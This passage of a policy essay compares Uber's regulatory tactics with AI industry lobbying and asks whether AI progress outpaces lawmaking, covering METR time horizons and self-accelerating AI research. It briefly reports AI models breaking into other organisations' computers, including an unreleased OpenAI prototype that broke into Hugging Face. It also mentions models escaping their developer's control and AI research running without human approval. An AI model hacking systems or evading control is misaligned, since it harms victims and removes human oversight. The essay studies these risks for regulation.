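Passengers gained most clearly, because Uber was usually cheaper and quicker than a taxi. Taxi owners lost, because the value of a medallion, the permit to run a New York taxi, fell by about four-fifths between 2013 and 2017. This loss was partly the end of an unfair advantage, since the city's limit on the number of taxis had raised the price of medallions and kept passengers waiting. But it was hard on drivers who had borrowed to buy one.

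Uber's drivers did less well than its passengers. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) point out that neither group had much independent power. Uber mobilised both when it wanted something from a legislature, but it had no reason to mobilise drivers for higher pay. Drivers took their complaints to court instead, but had not succeeded by 2018. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports workers' rights, counts 34 states that define ride-hailing drivers as non-employees or exempt them from employment protections.

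The drivers' position has improved since then. *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford thesis, reports that recent laws have given hundreds of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively. New York City also capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, three years after Uber defeated the idea. A company's political victory may therefore be temporary, but a three-year delay is hard on drivers who need higher pay.

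Cities lost power too. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, counted 41 states that had removed some or all of their cities' authority over ride-hailing (*Uber State Interference*, 2018). In Texas, a state law cancelled 20 cities' rules in May 2017. There is a decent argument for statewide rules, since drivers cross city boundaries all day. But Mobility Lab found that Uber and Lyft sought state laws partly to escape stricter local ones, and that they ended up with far less regulation than other companies that drive passengers for hire.

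The companies probably didn't need to override cities to survive. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that 31 of the 40 largest American cities (77.5%) had approved ride-hailing, so the dispute in most large cities was about the conditions on which Uber could operate. Collier and colleagues call the result "challenger capture", because the newcomer largely got its way while taxis stayed under a separate set of rules. Although regulatory entrepreneurship gave passengers a better service, the public did not get a fair negotiation over other issues.

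### When popularity was not enough

The strategy often fails. Aereo, a start-up founded in 2010, streamed broadcast television to subscribers without paying the broadcasters. It assigned each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and argued that this made the service legal. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2014, and Aereo was bankrupt within months. Its service depended on federal copyright law, so one decision closed it everywhere, whereas Uber could lose in one city and keep growing in others. Aereo also still had too few users to put pressure on Congress.

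Uber itself has lost in places with less sympathetic governments. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, and notes that responses ranged from a welcome to legal bans. In 2015, a German court stopped Uber's service with unlicensed drivers.

Voters can also recognise when a proposed law unduly favours its backers. In 2015 a group of investors called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a ballot measure that would have legalised marijuana and given its backers the exclusive right to grow recreational marijuana in Ohio. Almost two-thirds of voters rejected it. In 2023 Ohioans approved a different measure that legalised the drug without that monopoly, which suggests that many had objected to the monopoly more than to marijuana. Passengers asked to save Uber never got a similar chance to accept the service but reject the other terms.

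### Why rules come to serve an industry

Taxi owners had influenced the law long before Uber did. In a 1971 passage that Dickinson quotes, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A regulator can legally block a company's competitors, which the company can't do itself. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air travel and had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

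Mancur Olson, another economist, had explained in 1965 why the public puts up with this. Imagine a city that limits the number of taxis.

| | Number of people | Effect on each, per year | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi owners | 1,000 | +$30,000 | +$30 million |
| Passengers | 2 million | −$20 | −$40 million |

The limit makes the city $10 million a year worse off. But each owner would happily pay $2,000 towards a lobbying campaign, for a total of $2 million. Few passengers would spend an evening at a council meeting to save $20, and each would benefit if others did the work, so most would stay at home.

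Barry and Pollman think regulatory entrepreneurs can sometimes correct this imbalance. If Uber expects to earn $15 million a year in the city, it has a reason to pay for a campaign that organises the two million people who each lose $20. A passenger can take part through its app in a few seconds.

Unfortunately, the company organising the campaign chooses its cause. If the city proposed a minimum wage for drivers that added 50 cents to each fare, Uber could use the same button to oppose it, and passengers would see the extra 50 cents but not the drivers' argument for the wage. Barry and Pollman accept that these companies pursue their own interests and that the results can harm society. A popular chatbot could reach far more voters than Uber did, and its developer could ask them to oppose a safety law.

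### People with a solution ready

Industries don't always keep the rules they want. Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over entry and fares in 1978, although most major airlines had opposed the change. Economists had criticised the board for years. Then inflation made cheaper flights politically attractive, and Senate hearings drew attention to how much the rules cost passengers.

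The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, solutions and political moods develop largely separately. A new law becomes likely when all three come together, but the opportunity may last only a few months. "Policy entrepreneurs", as Kingdon called them, prepare for it by promoting a solution for years. When the opportunity comes, they attach their solution to whatever problem is worrying politicians. They may be officials, academics or campaigners, and many have no business to protect.

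Independent verification of AI followed this pattern. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed licensed private regulators in 2020, when few politicians worried about AI. By the summer of 2026, AI models were breaking into other organisations' computers, and members of Congress needed ideas for legislation. Verification was already available as a proposal, and versions of it soon appeared in several bills.

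This shows that people with ideas can shape the law without millions of customers. But a ready solution doesn't always fit the problem. Private regulators suit self-driving cars better than frontier models, but the opportunity to introduce them arose with frontier models. Clark's role also shows that the categories can overlap, since he later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that verifiers would inspect.

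### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

If companies can gain by influencing the law, they may put less effort into better products. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti tested this in *Connecting to Power* (2023), using Italian data from 1993 to 2014. Local politicians in Italy can keep ordinary jobs, so the economists matched the national register of local politicians with social security records to see which companies employed them. They also used company accounts, European patents and election results.

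"Connecting to Power" describes a leadership paradox, in which the companies with the largest market shares were much more likely than their competitors to employ politicians and much less likely to innovate. Industries with more politically connected companies also had fewer new entrants.

These patterns don't prove that the connections were responsible, because a large, old company might both attract politicians and innovate less. The economists therefore looked at very close elections. When a party wins by a few votes, the result is partly luck, so companies that employ one of its politicians should be similar to companies that employ someone from the losing side. After such elections, the companies connected to the winners grew faster in employment and revenue, but their productivity did not improve.

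This is good evidence that political connections help a company grow without making it more efficient. The evidence on innovation is weaker, because the close elections show what caused the growth but not what caused the shortage of patents. Some of the growth may have been useful, if politicians helped companies get through pointless paperwork. The long-term danger is that a newcomer with a better product faces the same paperwork without a politician's help.

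Frontier AI companies don't fit the pattern yet, because they are both very innovative and very active in politics. The Italian results are more of a warning about what could happen once a few of them have secured their positions.

### Whether capture is an argument against government

Dickinson uses Stigler and Olson to argue against new technology laws. He expects that companies like Google and Facebook would shape any rules meant to restrain them, and that small competitors would suffer. Thierer makes a related argument for evasive entrepreneurs, who can challenge rules that established companies would otherwise defend indefinitely.

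Both are right that companies can capture a new regulator, but having no regulator can also be the result of lobbying. Uber and Lyft lobbied hard to remove cities' powers, so the lighter rules in those 41 states were no more neutral than the taxi limits they replaced. The risk of capture is a reason not to leave the decision to whoever is best organised, whether that is a taxi owner who wants more rules or a technology company that wants fewer.

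Regulatory capture counts against entrepreneurs as well as governments, because companies are the ones capturing officials. Someone who distrusts officials for giving in to companies has little reason to trust those companies to govern themselves.

Courts have an advantage here because federal judges don't need campaign donations and they hear both sides of a case. This supports Dickinson's preference for general law, although a large company can still afford better lawyers than most people who sue it. For legislatures, Wen's results suggest that public hearings and well-staffed members are better protection than passing fewer laws.

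### An industry surprised by the president it backed

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that AI companies had not captured the federal government. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, says the industry had bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach. When his administration began vetting models and restricting their release, some in the industry missed the Biden administration's regulation.

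Paul Lekas, of a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". But companies were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the administration had dismissed the risks and therefore hadn't hired the experts it now needed. The complaint is fair, though Khan is not a neutral critic.

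The companies had influence over a policy but no legal right to it, so the president could reverse it in a few weeks. That gave them a good reason to want a statute that limited the government as well as themselves.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had been making to lawmakers since June.

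The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of severe harm. Hashim describes several provisions that would make it difficult to block even such a model. The table lists a possible justification for each provision and the main objection to it.

| Provision | Possible justification | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which owes no deference to officials or evaluators | A president can't punish a company by blocking its model | Judges may lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous model |
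| Evaluators certify themselves, and developers may pay them | Officials can't license only evaluators who agree with them | Evaluators will compete to be cheap and undemanding |
| States can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Developers avoid conflicting orders from 50 states | Nobody else can act if the federal government fails to |
| The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Officials can't keep changing the rules | Only Congress can update them, while AI changes within months |

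The administration had recently taken Anthropic's best models away from the public, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A company worried only about unfair officials would not need to bias the court's decision toward keeping the model available.

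The draft would have made Anthropic accept outside evaluations that no federal law now requires, and Hashim praises its provisions on security, on models that escape their developer's control and on automated AI research. But he thinks the bill could prevent Congress from passing a stronger law later.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how a company with a reputation for promoting safety had to defend its draft bill. Within days, its head of federal affairs had promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Wen's study of ride-hailing would predict this. A company's draft is most persuasive when legislators read it in private, and this one lost much of its appeal once other people could read it too. Congress can't rely on leaks, but it could require companies to publish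 any draft bill they give to a member, which would put almost no burden on an honest company.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national rules over state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

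The industry's groups had the larger budget, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, judged that they had a poor election and that the groups favouring safety had a good one. It doubted that AI had decided many contests, apart from some local races and ballot measures, so the result mostly shows that money couldn't make voters like an unpopular position. The spending may still have had effects that election results don't show, since a legislator who fears a $5 million advertising campaign might quietly drop a bill.

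Anthropic funded candidates who wanted stricter rules and, a few months later, circulated a bill that safety advocates considered too weak. Both actions could be sincere, since a company can want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it, so this is not simply a conflict between companies and the public. Voters who judged the company's intentions by its donations would have learned more from reading its draft bill.

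### Founders, incumbents and open-model developers

"The industry" is a misleading phrase in these arguments, because a rule that helps one AI company can ruin another.

| | What it probably wants from the law | What would hurt it most |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up founder using AI in a regulated profession | Permission to operate, and cheap access to models | Old licensing rules, or paperwork designed for giants |
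| Large frontier developer | One predictable national rule | Sudden orders to withdraw a model, or 50 different state laws |
| Developer of open models | Freedom to publish, and no liability for what strangers do with its models | A duty to monitor or withdraw models after release |

Only the first is fully a regulatory entrepreneur. A start-up whose AI renews prescriptions can't legally operate until a state changes the rule that reserves the job for doctors. Like Uber, it might launch anyway and ask grateful patients to defend it. But a passenger can tell whether a ride was cheap and quick, while a patient may not discover for years that a prescription was wrong, so officials could learn much less from the start-up's popularity than from Uber's about whether the old rule should go.

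A frontier developer can already sell its main product, so it lobbies mostly over future rules. It might welcome an expensive audit requirement that kept competitors out. Spending thresholds like those in the July FRONTIER Act reduce this advantage, but a founder who hopes to grow still has to plan for crossing them.

The main problem for open-model developers is that they can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, and money can't solve that. A law requiring every developer to be able to switch off a dangerous model would inconvenience Anthropic but effectively ban open models. Congress might decide that such a ban is justified for the most dangerous models, but it should decide this openly, after hearing from the people who build and use open models, rather than find out later that it passed a ban in a clause a competitor helped to write.

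## Whether faster AI widens the gap or helps governments close it

New York's cap on ride-hailing cars came three years late but still suited the business, because Uber had changed little between 2015 and 2018. Taxis, chemical plants and mortgage bonds also changed slowly enough for late laws to be useful. Whether a late law would be useful for AGI depends on how much AI changes while the law is pending, and on whether governments can use AI to pass laws faster.

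### How far AI moves during a delay

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes people, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

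If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months to take effect, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. On METR's original tasks, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) noted when it expanded the set. On the expanded set, it has doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

| Delay | Growth if *d* is 7 months | Growth if *d* is 4.3 months |
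|---|---|---|
| 3 months, like China's rules on generative AI | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 months, like California's SB 53 | 2.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 18 months, like the wait in the draft SAFE AI Act | 5.9 times | 18 times |
| 38 months, like the EU's AI Act | 43 times | Over 450 times |

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a doubling every four months, which would make the tasks models can do about 23 times longer after 18 months. With an 18-fold increase, a model that could do five-hour tasks when Congress passed a law would have successors doing 90-hour tasks, more than two weeks' work, by the time the law applied.

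Even specialists misjudge this growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5. The true figure for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

The factor depends only on the ratio of *L*, the time a law takes, to *d*, the time a model needs to double its horizon. If AI halves both, the factor stays at 18. If *d* halves and the law still takes 18 months, the factor is squared, to more than 300. If only *L* halves, the factor falls to about 4. A government therefore has to speed up as much as AI does just to keep the gap from growing.

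### What the doubling time leaves out

A time horizon 18 times longer doesn't make a model 18 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each unit is the same amount of extra ability, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat.

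The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error either way would mean that horizons grow by a factor of between about 14 and 25 over 18 months. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

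METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with full instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

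METR has started testing models on messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful.

How much a model's time horizon grows during the delay matters less to a legislator than whether the model becomes able to do something it couldn't do before, such as break into a hospital's network. Doubling the horizon might be enough. Hacking also resembles METR's tasks more closely than most jobs do, because the attacker can tell immediately whether an attack has worked. METR's measure is therefore a better guide to how quickly a cybersecurity law will go out of date than to how quickly employers will replace accountants.

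### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same. It would shorten if AI took over the work of improving AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion".

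William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, developed the argument for policy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that can replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a law that took three years to pass would come after 30 years' worth of change. New weapons, attempts to seize power and disputes over the rights of digital minds could arise within a few years of one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help with many of these problems, but say governments must prepare for some of them now, because those will arise before AI can help.

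Whether progress explodes depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each "step" is as much progress as researchers now make in a year, and completing a step doubles their speed.

| Each step compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All later steps would fit within 24 months |
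| 1.5 times as hard | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | All later steps would fit within 48 months |
| Twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress continues at today's speed |

Shortages of chips or electricity would stop progress in the first two rows well before it reached infinity. But the rows look similar early on. After 18 months, researchers would have completed two steps in the top row and one and a half in the bottom one. If a legislature waited until then to see which row was right, and took another 18 months to pass a law, the law would come a year too late in the top row.

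The best evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

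Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation. A single doubling of speed doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, because it fits every row of the table. To tell the rows apart, METR would need to measure whether the next step takes less time again.

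Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and says that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He concedes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Salvaggio is suspicious of the exercise, citing METR's close ties with the industry and Anthropic's approaching stock market listing. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

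The redactions should worry legislators more than the listing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions leave Congress to decide how urgently to legislate without the facts it needs. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Members could read the full report in a closed session, as they do with military secrets, without handing it to Anthropic's rivals.

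### Why better models may not change society quickly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much more slowly than it improves. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, summarises the three stages they describe. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. Diffusion is the slow stage because firms have to retrain people, rewrite contracts and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

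Bullock and colleagues describe an example of this slowness in government, where a tax department tried an AI system for detecting fake companies. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no process for following up the warnings, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

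Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive one doesn't refute it. The relevant evidence is what people do with AI, and it is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Adoption is fast by these measures, but a law firm can buy a thousand subscriptions and still organise its work as it did before.

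Narayanan has not changed his mind after seeing Anthropic's data on automating its own research. In reply to a chart from the company, he points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need people, they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects that in other work, too, AI will do whatever people can specify as a task, people will do the hard-to-define work in between, and their pace will limit the whole process. Kapoor was likewise unsurprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

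METR's estimate is some evidence against this prediction, because a faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores is closer to a real outcome than a count of lines of code. But Narayanan would not accept higher benchmark scores as proof that users are better off.

Slow adoption gives legislators more time to deal with harms that depend on many people changing how they work. An AI that excels at accounting, for example, won't make payroll tax revenue collapse unless employers use it and stop hiring people. Slow adoption gives legislators no extra time for dangers that can arise before a model has any customers. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype that nobody outside OpenAI had adopted. AI developers are also the quickest to adopt their own models, so self-improvement could accelerate while hospitals are still negotiating contracts.

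Narayanan accepts that his reassurance would fail if AI could build its successors with nobody involved. That would remove the human bottleneck, which he values because it keeps people in control. He considers this closed loop a much better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. The draft SAFE AI Act already takes a similar approach, as it would let CAISI limit automated AI research. Inspectors could ask who approves each stage of a research programme and whether that person understands it, without having to determine how fast AI is improving.

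### Governments that use AI on their own laws

Governments have begun to use AI for lawmaking, and it saves the most time in drafting. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He had a full draft within seconds. His colleagues passed it unanimously, and he waited until it became law to tell them that ChatGPT had written it.

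In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a much bigger plan, a Regulatory Intelligence Office whose AI system is to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. At that rate, a law that now takes 18 months would take less than five and a half, and models' horizons would grow about 2.4 times during the wait instead of 18 times. But the 70% figure was a forecast made on the day of the launch. The Emirates also have less to negotiate than most countries, since their national assembly can only advise and voters elect only half its members.

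American officials have mostly used AI to remove rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The team hoped to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026, and had built a tool to find those that no statute required. At the housing department, the tool had been used to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places and marked correct regulations as faulty.

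Most federal regulations were still in force when the deadline passed. This was predictable, because repealing a rule normally takes the same procedure as making one, and listing 100,000 candidates for repeal is only the first step. Ohio's less ambitious effort has used software since 2020 to find outdated and duplicate passages, and state officials said by 2024 that they had cut 2.2 million words.

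The US Transportation Department also wants AI to write rules. Records ProPublica published in January 2026 describe a plan to use Google's Gemini to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department's top lawyer said rules only had to be "good enough". That standard may be adequate for a rule about paperwork, but the department also regulates aircraft and gas pipelines, where a missed exception could kill people.

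In 2025 the British government used its AI tool Consult to sort more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials who had read the replies. The government estimated that officials spend 75,000 days a year on this kind of analysis. Consult has the best evidence of all these projects because its results were compared with those of people doing the same work. None of the other projects has shown that AI produces better laws, or even that it brings them into effect sooner.

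### The steps that AI can shorten

| Step | What AI can do faster | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Search complaints and incident reports | Waiting for harms to appear |
| Drafting | Write text and look for conflicts with other laws | Deciding what the law should achieve |
| Public comment | Sort and summarise replies | Letting people read the proposal and answer it |
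| Bargaining | Suggest compromises | Persuading each side to accept one |
| Judicial review | Find precedents and draft arguments | Hearing both sides |

Suppose that an 18-month process consists of 8 months of drafting, analysis and reading comments, and 10 months of bargaining, voting and waiting. If AI cut the first part by 90%, the whole process would take 10.8 months, and eliminating that part entirely would still leave 10. With models' horizons still doubling every 4.3 months, they would grow by a factor of 5.7 over those 10.8 months, compared with 18 over the original 18 months. But if AI research also became twice as fast, they would grow by a factor of about 32, and the gap would be wider than it was without AI's help.

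AI should therefore help agencies more than legislatures. Agencies spend years on studies and drafts before they propose their most difficult rules, whereas Senate bills rarely stall for lack of drafting time. An AI system could have proposed a compromise on the first day of the six-month negotiation over New York's RAISE Act, but the governor and legislators would still have had to decide what they could defend to voters.

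Some of the remaining time is useful, because people who lose a political argument are more likely to obey the resulting law if they had a real chance to object. If an agency used AI to summarise 200,000 comments in an hour and issued its rule the next morning, the commenters would reasonably suspect that nobody had considered their views. AI could also slow lawmaking, since opponents can use it to flood an agency with objections or draft a hundred amendments.

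A better approach is to do the slow steps early by bargaining over a trigger clause before a danger appears. In an emergency, officials would then mostly need to do testing and analysis, and AI can help with both.

### Critics who would drop AGI from the debate

Some scholars think lawmakers should not be planning for AGI at all. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the idea of AGI to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes policy. They deny that AGI could give us a bureaucracy without people. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects even to the term "AI". It covers chess programs, protein models, translation software and chatbots, which have little in common, and she argues that grouping them together is part of the sales pitch.

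The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a company can use the promise of a future breakthrough to excuse almost any harm it does now. For example, Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, has dismissed worries about data centres' energy use by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute says that the apparent inevitability of AGI also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about AI that already affects people. It blames both the companies and those who warn of extinction, because both describe AI as immensely powerful and reduce the debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

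The institute also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars pursuing general advances in AI and largely failed. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. Models have improved so much since then that the survey is now a poor reason to dismiss that possibility.

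The political complaint has held up better. A tenant whose landlord uses software to reject her application needs a law whether or not AGI arrives, and a legislature that spends its year on superintelligence may not pass one. But governments have still acted amid concern about powerful AI. That concern led to several bills in Congress in 2026, and Europe banned nudification tools in the same year that it argued over high-risk systems.

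Bender's objection is useful for drafting statutes, since "AI" can cover a spam filter and "AGI" has no agreed test. Legislators can avoid both problems by naming the conduct or ability that worries them, such as running automated research without human approval or breaking into computer networks. A law written that way would apply to a dangerous model even if experts still disagreed about whether it was AGI.
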